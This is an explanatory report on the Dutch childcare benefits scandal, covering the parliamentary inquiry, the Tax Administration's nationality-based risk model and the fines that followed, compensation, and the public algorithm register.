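# The Dutch childcare benefits inquiry and the algorithm rules that followed

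## What the parliamentary hearings established, and why the government resigned

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019. It reclaimed the money, in some cases sums close to a normal annual salary. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The committee established that a rigid law, an anti-fraud drive and compliant courts had turned small errors into ruinous debts, regardless of how a parent had come under suspicion. It did not investigate how the agency used nationality in profiling. The case has become a standard reference in debates about government algorithms because the Tax Administration used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff would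 check.

### How childcare benefit worked

Childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) has existed since 2005 and covers part of parents' childcare costs. Parents receive it in advance, based on estimates, and the final amount follows once their actual income and costs are known. Parents with lower incomes receive more, so the poorest families also had the most to repay when something went wrong. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the rules. The Benefits office (Toeslagen), then part of the Tax Administration, granted, paid, checked and reclaimed the money.

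The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, a 2005 law, governed the payment and recovery of benefits. It had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when the outcome was unreasonably harsh. According to the committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020; English edition *Unprecedented injustice*, House of Representatives, 2020), the Council of State advised the government in 2004 to include such a clause. (The Council both advises on bills and acts as the highest court for these disputes.) The cabinet declined, on the ground that an office with so many payments to make had to run like a machine. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add the clause, but it never came to a vote.

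The system also started in a hurry, and until 2011 the Benefits office had such poor computer systems that it could check claims only after awarding them, sometimes five years later. Only fraudsters benefited from the delay, and an honest parent could repeat a mistake for years before hearing of it.

### From a fraud case to a family's debt

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The "Bulgarian fraud" did not involve childcare benefit, but much of the reaction fell on parents who claimed it. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) of Finance responsible for the Tax Administration, went to the Benefits office in person to demand a tougher approach. He told parliament that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new ministerial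 committee on fraud, which wrote in its policy letter that action should be proportionate and that error differs from deceit, but by then the Benefits office was already working differently.

The office also had a financial incentive to be strict. Under a 2013 "business case", it received €25 million a year for extra checks, €16.5 million of it from the childcare budget, and had to earn the sum back every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of Benefits at the time, testified that the revenue came from ordinary corrections, such as refusing applicants who had no entitlement. That may be so, but the target also delayed the handling of parents' objections. In December 2018, on her second day in the job, his successor Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks, because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months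 on checks that counted towards the business case.

In August 2013 the Tax Administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue organisers of fraud, including suspect childminding agencies. CAF could not stop payments itself and passed its findings to the Benefits office. Until mid-2016, that office often stopped the benefit of every parent on an agency's books and then demanded extensive paperwork from each parent. Under this group-based approach, suspicion of the agency was enough to stop a parent's benefit, even without a reason to suspect the parent. In February 2014 the anti-fraud management team lowered the threshold for stopping payments from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

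That month Hans Blokpoel, managing director of the Tax Administration, described the parents on such lists as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". This "80/20" ratio was not based on any figures. Blokpoel said under oath that it was an assumption, and that he had meant it as a warning that innocent people would suffer. Director general Peter Veld accepted the method even though the ratio implied that one parent in five was honest. The management team decided to raise the dilemma with politicians, but the item stayed on its action list for a long time and then disappeared. Veld testified that he had told politicians more than once that the innocent would suffer with the guilty, but the committee could not establish that anyone had explained the 80/20 dilemma to them.

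The best-known case, CAF 11, shows how little evidence the method required. In 2011 a municipal health service made two reports about a childminding agency called Dadim. CAF visited sixteen childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, more than a month before CAF inspected the agency itself, the Benefits office decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. After the inspection, investigators and prosecutors concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against public bodies, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), which found that 232 of these families had been treated disproportionately harshly and recommended compensation. A legal specialist inside the Benefits office had also recommended compensation that March, but management had not followed the advice. For nearly two more years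 the ministry regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case.

The all-or-nothing approach, which predates the Bulgarian fraud, made stopped payments so destructive. In 2009 the Benefits office was investigating De Appelbloesem, an agency that offered parents "free" childcare without the contribution they were supposed to pay. The office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. The State Advocate advised a lower benefit and an individual assessment, but called the strict reading, under which they would get nothing, arguable. The office adopted the strict reading and sought approval from the courts instead of from ministers. After the Council of State upheld it, the office also applied it to administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

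In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,800. The parents must pay the remaining €1,200, but they fail to pay €500 of it. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they lose the entire benefit and must repay €10,800, or €450 a month for 24 months, even though the childcare provider has already received the money. Under a proportionate rule, they are entitled to 11,500/12,000 of the benefit, or €10,350, because that is the fraction of the costs they have paid, and they must repay €450 in total.

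Officials and ministers saw the problem early. In late 2012 Weekers wanted to ask the De Appelbloesem parents to pay only their missing contributions. On 19 December the Council of State approved full recovery in one such case. His officials then told him the law left no other option, and he gave way. In late 2014 the Tax Administration proposed reclaiming no more than the unpaid contribution. Officials at Social Affairs did not want a change, and neither ministry's political leadership pressed the issue. Full recovery continued until the Council of State abandoned its case law in October 2019 and the cabinet introduced proportionate decisions that December.

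A family that could not afford €450 a month could in principle ask for a repayment plan based on its means, usually with no further payments after two years. The Tax Administration refused such a plan if it thought "malice or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*) was likely. The family then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if it missed them, the state could seize its car or force the sale of its home. The label could also exclude people from debt counselling. A common reason for the label was that a parent had reported late that childcare had stopped.

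Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. In a random check that the government reported to parliament in 2020, the label was unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases, because officials had recorded no proper reason, had no clear evidence, or had never told the parents the grounds. In a February 2016 memo, officials proposed applying the label automatically, without verification, to parents who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, in order to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The committee could not determine what became of that proposal.

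### What the committee examined and found

The House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, set up the interrogation committee on 2 July 2020 (the official English text calls it an inquiry committee). Its eight members had to report before Christmas. They heard ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath from 16 to 26 November and presented their report on 17 December. The House had asked them to examine what ministers and top officials knew and did between 2013 and November 2019. The remit excluded junior officials and the role of the House itself, though the committee was to mention that role where it was prominent. The members went back to the 2005 legislation to examine the all-or-nothing approach.

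The committee's findings went beyond its assignment. *Unprecedented injustice* opens with the finding that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. According to the report, the administration had run the benefit as a mass process with little regard for individual circumstances. The cabinet and parliament, as lawmakers, had passed an inflexible law and paid too little attention to proportionality. The administrative courts had for years helped uphold a harsher application of the law than it required.

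The committee's experts disagreed about whether the Benefits office could have escaped that case law on its own. Professor Marseille testified that the courts would surely have accepted a milder policy if the office had chosen one in 2009. Professor Zijlstra, who wrote a paper on the rulings for the committee, thought the office had almost no legal room after the first judgments, and that the judges could conceivably have changed course earlier but probably would not have. The disagreement affects how to divide the blame between the office and the courts. On either view, the office made the first choice, against its lawyer's preferred advice.

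The committee found that Weekers, his successor Eric Wiebes, social affairs minister Lodewijk Asscher and Rutte had all helped start the hard line, but that they received signals about its effects in fragments, usually tied to one agency. State secretary Menno Snel had a clearer view. From June 2019 he knew that the CAF 11 parents had been victims of tunnel vision, and that summer he learned how many parents other CAF cases involved. He still let forced recovery in those cases continue until the House insisted on a halt in November.

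Parliament had often received information that was late, incomplete or wrong. In September 2017, weeks after the Ombudsman's report, Wiebes wrote to the House that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering among the parents. He later called that answer idiotic under oath. Ministers also withheld documents on the ground that they contained officials' "personal policy views", which the committee thought they applied too broadly. The committee also had trouble obtaining documents.

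Testimony under oath suited these questions because witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, and members could put a memo in front of a former minister and ask what he had made of it. The public learned from this testimony that the 80/20 ratio was guesswork. But honest witnesses can still forget or disagree. Blokpoel and Veld described the all-or-nothing approach as a major headache at the top of the Tax Administration, while Wiebes reread the memo he had received in 2014 and found no alarm in it. He could not remember hearing of the 80/20 dilemma at all. Witnesses at that level also cannot establish how often something happened on the work floor. The figure of 94% came from a check of files, and the memo about automatic labels reached the House the day after the last hearing.

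The hearings are weak evidence about the algorithm. *Unprecedented injustice* states that blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality were outside the committee's remit, and the Dutch original says the same. The report contains a short passage on the risk classification model, the self-learning system that selected applications for a manual check. The passage says the model's processing was discriminatory, but the committee took that finding from the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the Dutch privacy regulator, which had investigated the matter earlier in 2020.

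### The resignation and the compensation

Rutte's third cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte, finance minister Wopke Hoekstra and Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, had all testified, and Wiebes left office at once. Asscher had resigned as leader of the Labour Party the day before. The breadth of the findings helps to explain why the whole cabinet resigned. The committee had described a failure of the state over fifteen years and several ministries, so one minister's departure would have been an inadequate response. The political consequences were limited because elections were already due in March and the other ministers stayed on as caretakers. In its reply to the report, the cabinet promised to speed up redress, with at least €30,000 for each victim. It also promised to give parliament the official memos behind its decisions and to stop using "personal policy views" as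 a reason to withhold them.

Redress has taken far longer than anyone then suggested. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 people had registered by 31 December 2025, and the recovery agency had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Of these, 43,301 had received at least €30,000. Compensation includes 25% of the amount a parent lost and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted. For the invented family above, these two parts would come to €2,700 and, after ten years of trouble, €10,000, so the €30,000 minimum would apply. Most parents, 26,532 of them, received no more than the minimum, while 1,864 received over €90,000. The average was about €40,400.

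People who helped produce the administrative count of recognised victims dispute it. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC also saw internal emails and memos with warnings that senior officials and politicians had ignored, and the ministry is not reclaiming the money. If the sources are right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims under the rules. The count can also be too low. About 14,740 parents were recognised only at a second, fuller assessment, after an initial check had not identified them as victims.

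The government told parliament that it had paid over €1.7 billion in standard compensation by the end of 2025, according to answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The budget for the whole operation, which also covers debts, further damages and help for children and former partners, was €11.3 billion, according to a copy of government answers on berthub.eu. Claims for further damages are now the slow part of the operation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that a foundation handling one of the two routes for these claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's deadline of the end of 2027. A month later, the government was expected to miss that deadline, and state secretary Sandra Palmen told the House that a year's delay would cost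 some €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

More people may also have a claim. In parliamentary questions of 3 December 2026, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*) raised a judgment published on 25 November. The district court in The Hague had held the State liable for harm to one victim's children, who had brought the case themselves.

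### Parliament returns to profiling

In January 2021, within weeks of the committee's report, the House adopted motions on the subject the report had omitted, the government's use of algorithms and of data about people's descent. These motions led to the public algorithm register. In February 2022 the House established a full committee of inquiry into fraud policy and public services, whose remit expressly included the use of discriminatory risk profiles and the sharing of data. That committee held 40 public hearings in the autumn of 2023 and reported on 26 February 2024.

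The English summary of the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law") gives conclusions that the 2020 hearings could not. It found that structural deficiencies in risk-based supervision had made certain groups more likely to be suspected of fraud, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. Agencies had disregarded legal frameworks, failed to use safeguards, and worsened the harm to people by passing on unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores. These findings cover social security and benefits as a whole, so they place the childcare case in a wider pattern but don't measure what any single model did. The committee held that the underlying patterns still existed in 2024. It recommended a larger budget for the Data Protection Authority and legal accountability for the government when it discriminates.

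## What inspection of the risk model showed

Most of the public evidence about the risk classification model comes from two documents. The first is the Data Protection Authority's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The regulator began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. Its inspectors examined the Benefits office's systems, took statements from the director and staff, and demanded eight of the model's scorecards, which list the points each application could gain or lose. The second is a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the finance ministry. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen sent it on 26 November 2021, with more than seventy internal documents, after a member of parliament asked her to publish the system.

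The scorecards are the strongest evidence, because officials made them to run the model rather than to explain it to an inspector. But the oldest dates from March 2016, and the office did not document earlier training, so the evidence for the first three years is mostly what officials said afterwards.

### From draft decision to manual check

Officials built the model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits and used it from April of that year until November 2019. They started with a set of indicators and with applications that staff had already checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. Training measured how well each indicator separated correct applications from incorrect ones and set cut-off points. For example, if errors were more common when the childcare was far from the home, the cut-off might be ten kilometres. An indicator that separated the two groups sharply received a large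 weight, and a value typical of correct applications lowered the risk score.

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, they included the type of childcare, the parent's income, age and benefit debts, the number of children, and whether the parent had a partner. A small parental contribution often weighed heavily, because staff had found more errors in these applications.

Once a month, the office turned its draft decisions into formal ones and paid the benefits. Just before that, the model gave every draft a risk score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. A second automatic filter removed files in which a check would interfere with other work, such as handling an objection, and the drafts with the highest scores then went to staff for a manual check. Staff tested each application against the legal conditions and asked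 the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection.

In the meantime, parents applying for the first time could go without the benefit for one month and sometimes several. Parents already receiving it kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for.

Accounts differ on how many applications went to staff. According to the Data Protection Authority, an employee said that the 100 highest-scoring applications were selected each month. The office had also stated that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring ones below that. According to the finance ministry's letter, the number depended on how many staff were available. The first and last accounts would agree if staff could check about 100 applications a month, but neither document establishes this.

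"Self-learning" meant that officials periodically retrained the model. Each time, they added newly checked applications to the examples and produced a new scorecard. Retraining changed the weights and could show that an indicator no longer predicted anything. Staff had chosen most of the indicators in 2013, and they sometimes added or removed one.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that could change its own workings "independently and autonomously", and calls it a black box. The model could change its weights this way, but not its choice of indicators. It was a black box to parents and caseworkers, but the office's data specialists had a card showing the points for each indicator.

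### The nationality indicator

The May 2018 scorecard has a line for the applicant's nationality. A value of 1 adds 8 points, as does a missing or unknown nationality, and a value of 0 subtracts 1 point. The excerpt that the regulator printed does not label either value, but 1 probably means that the applicant was not Dutch, because officials said that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk score. The director of Benefits added that this indicator alone could not produce a high score.

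Officials included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud. Staff had also found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the process. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

The risk model counted a parent with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch, so that parent scored the same as one with only Dutch nationality. The claim that the model targeted people with dual nationality is a common error. The model also did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, so a Swede and a Ghanaian received the same points.

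The Benefits office did misuse dual nationality elsewhere. It had copied second nationalities from the old population register and kept them after January 2014, when the new register stopped recording them for Dutch citizens. In May 2018 its system still held the dual nationalities of 1.4 million people. When the office received a fraud signal about a childcare provider, staff requested data on the parents involved, including any second nationality. In July 2013 the office also ordered monthly counts of applications by nationality. The regulator could not rule out that these counts included second nationalities, because an employee had deleted the queries and almost all the results.

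In two cases in 2014, the office responded to fraud signals by requesting data on applicants of a single nationality, about 6,000 Ghanaians in one case and 363 Bulgarians in the other. In the Ghanaian case, staff recorded that they had found no link between nationality and abuse.

### Why the indicator was unlawful

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Dutch law that preceded it, a public body may process personal data when its public task requires it, but not if a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose. Nationality matters for childcare benefit because foreign applicants must be lawfully resident, but the yes/no indicator was a poor measure of lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit could both be entitled to the benefit, yet each received extra points. The Data Protection Authority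 reasoned that an indicator combining nationality with registration or residence status would have been more accurate and less intrusive. The existing indicator was therefore unnecessary, which made it unlawful.

The finding of discrimination followed from the same comparison. Applicants with and without Dutch nationality were in comparable positions, but the model gave those without it a greater chance of a manual check. The office had to justify this difference in treatment and failed to do so.

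The regulator's alternative is weak in one respect, because it measures only whether someone is entitled to the benefit. Staff had also wanted to catch mistakes by people who found the application difficult, and people with a residence permit can make those too. But the minister did not contest the regulator's reasoning, and he conceded that the indicator had no proper, objective basis. Even if the indicator had predictive power, that alone would not have made it lawful.

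The regulator did not find racial discrimination sufficiently proven, because it had no evidence that the office aimed to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty International still calls the use of nationality racial profiling, because it regards scoring people's risk by nationality as differential treatment based on ethnicity. Amnesty applies a different test, inferring the designers' assumptions from their choice of indicator. The link to the Bulgarian fraud supports this inference, because officials extended a suspicion about one gang to every foreign applicant. But an ethnic purpose is harder to prove because all foreign nationalities were treated the same.

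Because a person manually reviewed every selected application, the regulator held that the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions did not apply, even though the reviewer did not know why the application had been selected.

### The fines of 2021 and 2022

On 25 November 2021, the day before Van Huffelen's letter, the Data Protection Authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) ("Decision to impose a fine"), the fines were this large partly because the Tax Administration had misled investigators. In July 2017 its director general had told them that the office held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Benefits corrected this only in April 2019.

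The fine of April 2022 concerned a different system, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). This was a blacklist on which the Tax Administration recorded suspicions of fraud. The trade publication Computable quoted the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that more than a quarter of a million people had been on it, often wrongly. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) lists six violations, with fines totalling €3.7 million.

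| Year | Violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Storing the dual nationality of Dutch citizens | €750,000 |
| 2021 | Using nationality as an indicator in the risk classification model | €1,000,000 |
| 2021 | Using nationality to detect organised fraud | €1,000,000 |
| 2022 | FSV: no legal basis for the blacklist | €1,000,000 |
| 2022 | FSV: no specific purpose described in advance | €750,000 |
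| 2022 | FSV: incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
| 2022 | FSV: keeping data far too long | €250,000 |
| 2022 | FSV: inadequate security | €500,000 |
| 2022 | FSV: consulting the internal privacy supervisor over a year late | €450,000 |

Only €1 million of the combined €6.45 million was for the model.

### Did the model reinforce its own bias?

Amnesty International also objects that the model's learning created a self-reinforcing discriminatory loop. In such a loop, a group with higher scores gets more checks, the checks uncover more errors, and retraining then raises the group's scores further. Whether this happens depends on which applications enter the training data and how officials label them.

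Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applications, of which 100 are wrong. Staff check 200 from the first group and 20 from the second, picked at random within each group. They find 20 errors in the first and 2 in the second. The first group has ten times as many known errors, but the error rate among checked applications is 10% in both. A model trained only on checked applications would have no basis in its data for scoring the groups differently.

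If every unchecked application counts as correct, however, the first group appears to have an error rate of 2% and the second 0.2%, a tenfold gap that comes entirely from how often each group was checked. According to the finance ministry's letter, the training examples were applications that staff had assessed by hand. If so, unchecked applications were not counted as correct in training, and this form of the loop did not occur.

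Missing paperwork could still create a gap in the recorded error rates. The letter acknowledges that the office wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or when the office failed to record them properly. Suppose such cases count as errors, and that among the checked parents with correct applications, 30 of 180 in the first group and 1 of 18 in the second lack a document. The recorded error rates are then 25% and 15%, although the true rates are still equal. If the model then sends more of the first group for checks, retraining repeats the mistake with more examples.

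The checked applications were not a random sample, because many were selected for their high model scores. Officials partly corrected for this by also assessing randomly selected applications and adding them to the training data. The letter does not give the share of training data that came from these random selections. Random selection also brings in low-scoring applications, but it does not help if staff label a correct application as wrong.

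The history of the nationality indicator is evidence against a runaway feedback loop. According to the ministry, the indicator's influence shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Officials removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer had predictive value, and from the rent model after April 2019. The scorecards confirm the removal from the childcare model, but evidence for the earlier decline relies more heavily on the ministry's account.

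Parents without Dutch nationality, parents without a partner and parents with a family income below €20,000 were over-represented among the model's 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. So were city dwellers and families with several children in childcare, long hours or a long distance to travel. Van Huffelen attributed part of this to demographics, since low-income families receive the highest benefits, but she could not rule out bias. She also admitted that officials had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial returns without thinking enough about its purpose and its results as a whole.

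Over-representation alone does not show that the scores were wrong. That would require knowing how often parents in each group actually made errors. The date of the scores also matters, but the letter gives only the date when officials explained them to an advisory committee, late 2019. If the scores date from after October 2018, foreign parents still ranked high without a nationality indicator, which would suggest that other indicators, such as income, were partly acting as proxies for nationality.

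### How much harm the model caused

The model was used only on provisional awards. Its direct effects were a check and a delay, which could themselves cause hardship. The large debts came later, from the all-or-nothing approach. Officials had intended to catch errors early to spare parents large repayments at the end of the year, but under this approach finding a small error could trigger a large repayment. A more accurate model would not have solved this problem, because it would have found more errors and the same harsh rule would have applied to more families.

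The model did affect which families faced that rule. In its decision on the fine, the Data Protection Authority held that the unnecessary use of nationality had increased applicants' risk of being wrongly treated as fraudsters. It estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. But this estimate also covers people whose second nationality the office stored and is not a count of families the model harmed.

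If the model sent 100 childcare applications a month to staff, it selected roughly 8,000 over its lifetime. That is less than a fifth of the number of parents the recovery agency had recognised as victims by the end of 2025, and many of those 8,000 checks may have ended without a debt. If the office instead checked every application that scored above 0.8, the total could be much higher.

Other parents came under suspicion through their childcare provider. The CAF team chose its cases without the model but occasionally requested risk scores to see whether a fraud signal involved many high-risk applications. The model could therefore strengthen a suspicion that had started elsewhere. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to discrimination, and calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

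Research on how people respond to algorithmic advice applies only partly here. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias, in which people follow recommendations too readily, and algorithm aversion, in which they follow them too little. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while accountability to others has reduced it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2022) discusses automation bias in government and "selective adherence" to algorithmic advice.

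Staff at the Benefits office had no score, so they could not simply defer to a high one, though they might still have assumed that a selected application was suspect. The lack of a score also meant they had no indication of what to look for and no specific reason to give the parent.

### The replacement pilot

The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. Management shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements. The office had not adequately described the privacy risks in a data protection impact assessment, and management adopted that assessment only in March 2021.

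Work on a replacement, the *behandelkeuzemodel* ("treatment choice model"), began in 2020. Its developers decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications and drew up indicators from practical experience. One indicator was a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the applicant does not know which amount to enter. A single indicator was enough to select an application. The model had no variable weights and no cut-off points set by training.

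In September 2021 the office decided to test this model on 500 rent benefit applications. Staff knew why each application had been selected, told the applicant why, and could offer help as well as make a correction. The office was still evaluating the pilot when Van Huffelen wrote to parliament that November. She promised that before any permanent use she would inform the House and have the model tested against human rights and anti-discrimination rules.

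## What the algorithm register and impact assessments disclose

After the scandal, the Dutch government set up the algorithm register, a public website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Parents could have learned from a complete entry that a model was selecting applications for checks. But many entries omit the information that mattered most in the childcare case, and no Dutch law requires public bodies to publish entries.

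### From motion to website

Van Huffelen, by then state secretary at the interior ministry (BZK), launched the register on 21 December 2022, almost two years after the January 2021 motion, according to her letter of that day (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). Two later ministry documents give the wrong date. In a letter of September 2025, the state secretary at the time put the launch in early 2022 (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). Three months earlier, his officials had put it in early 2023 in *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025).

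Van Huffelen called the register a first version, with data that staff had entered by hand. A second motion had asked for compulsory registration. She expected registration to become a legal duty in 2024 at the earliest, because the cabinet first had to define which algorithms the duty would cover and wait for the EU's AI Act. By June 2023 the broadcaster NOS was reporting criticism that the register was a sham. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the government conceded that some entries still had empty fields.

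### The categories

Ministries sort their algorithms into four categories, which the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) set out in a letter to parliament. Category A contains systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Category B contains impactful algorithms, which affect citizens or organisations. Category C contains algorithms that a government body publishes for other reasons, such as openness. Category D contains algorithms exempt from publication, so the register's website shows only the first three categories.

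In the spring of 2026 the Algorithm Register listed an AI matching system for recruiters as high-risk. It listed a decision tree that helps the healthcare inspectorate prioritise new care providers as impactful, and a model that forecasts bicycle traffic under "other algorithms". The impactful category also included a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for municipal office work and an analysis of interference from satellite networks, so the label is a poor guide to how much an algorithm could harm someone.

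### One Tax Administration entry

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration's *Payroll tax risk model* describes an algorithm for finding companies whose hired workers may really be employees. Such companies pay too little payroll tax, and their workers have less protection than employees. It combines several kinds of data to find signs of outside hiring, and staff can then question the company.

The data field lists citizen service numbers, company details, and data from payroll, turnover, corporation and income tax returns. It describes the corporation and income tax data only as "various" details, so a reader cannot tell which facts the algorithm uses. Under technical design, the Tax Administration says that it wrote the decision rules with subject experts and lawyers, and that the algorithm is not self-learning, so it does not change during use. An employee always decides whether to call,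 write to or visit a company. The entry also lists ten laws and regulations as the legal basis and describes regular checks on whether the data are still necessary.

The fields for the date use began and the impact assessment are empty. The considerations field explains why the algorithm is useful but lists no drawbacks. The entry does not give the decision rules, the number of companies selected, how often a selection proves justified, or any test for unequal treatment.

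These gaps are common. In June 2026, the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration had 41 entries on the register, 40 of which listed no impact assessment. The other entry, for an algorithm that reads notarial deeds, listed a data protection impact assessment. The Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal auditor, examined 37 entries from ten national bodies. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the auditors found the assessment field empty in two thirds of them. They also found that the considerations listed were almost all advantages and that outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

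Staff may have made an assessment without recording it on the website, so an empty field does not prove that none exists. But the Tax Administration had so far examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to a Data Protection Authority count reported in a Trouw headline carried by Drimble (*Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht*, 2026). If that examination included impact assessments, most of the empty fields probably mean that no assessment was made.

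A completed field can also mislead. The payroll tax entry states that an employee takes every supervisory step. But in November 2026 the Data Protection Authority concluded that the Tax Administration could not show that human intervention in its algorithmic decisions was meaningful, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026).

### How much of the government is in the register

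The register held 675 entries on 1 January 2025, about 1,000 by that September and 1,424 in May 2026. These figures do not show what share of government algorithms is public, because nobody has published a total. Purchased software is a particular gap, since five of the ten bodies the auditors examined had no process for registering it.

The finance ministry's letter of June 2025 gives totals for its agencies. The Tax Administration had identified 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39. It had combined some of these into a single description, which left 35 published entries, and it planned to finish the rest that year. Customs had already published all 48 of its impactful algorithms.

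The Benefits office was furthest behind. It had identified 26 impactful algorithms, some of which were groups of related algorithms, but had published only five entries. The ministry blamed the development of new algorithms and a shortage of staff. The office now planned to publish entries for 11 impactful algorithms in 2025 and for the rest in 2026.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, at least one algorithm aimed at childcare benefit parents was still missing from the register. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays reporting by de Volkskrant, names it as Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"). The benefits office has used it since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of benefit and offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. The office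 had not yet met its plan to register its impactful algorithms, unless it classed this one differently.

Disclosure is just as important for this algorithm, even though its purpose is benign. The Court of Audit warned in 2025 that information parents shared with their advisers could also end up in fraud detection, which a parent would want to know before deciding whether to accept help.

### The decision against a legal duty

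In January 2025 a parliamentary committee asked the government to explore a statutory duty to register algorithms. State secretary Van Marum answered on 9 September that such a duty was not appropriate "at this moment (yet)". Officials had set out the practical reasons in a June memo, writing that a duty would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive supervisory structure.

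The alternative appears in the memo's list of attachments as *verplichtende zelfregulering*, or "binding self-regulation". The interior ministry would turn its Algorithm Framework, a collection of rules and tools for public bodies, into a standard against which an independent IT auditor would assess each body. The body's board would then answer for the result to elected representatives, such as a municipal council. The arrangement would also give the national regulator a basis for its own supervision.

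The delay argument has some merit, since public bodies might wait for a legal definition before publishing anything. But Van Huffelen had promised to prepare a duty in 2022, and after two and a half years of voluntary registration the Tax Administration had dealt with fewer than half of its impactful algorithms. The cost argument is weaker, because self-regulation also needs auditors. Van Marum himself wrote that complete and accurate registration depends on solid supervision.

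The new arrangement also depends on a framework that few people use. The Auditdienst Rijk studied eight national bodies and found that six had been largely unfamiliar with it. Staff who build and manage algorithms considered it too complex. Only three of the eight bodies could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. The framework also focuses on AI and covers other algorithms less, including those used for automated risk selection, the kind of task the childcare model performed. The auditors proposed a decision tree to show each body which requirements apply to it.

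Members of parliament had wanted firmer rules. In the 2022–2023 session, a large majority backed a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz to make ministries register new high-risk algorithms and put them through a human rights test. Computable reported her objections that citizens had too little opportunity to check whether algorithms complied with the law and that public bodies rarely used the available tools. A later motion called for every ministry to provide a plan for registering its impactful algorithms, and this led to the finance ministry's figures. Another motion, in the Tweede Kamer's debate records for 2024–2025, concerned the government's refusal to give the House a list of possibly illegal algorithms.

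The government has not reversed its decision. In June 2026 Van Marum's successor, Eric van der Burg, promised more registrations and further work on the auditable framework, in Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). He also promised to report to the House in October on a possible change to the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how public bodies make and explain decisions.

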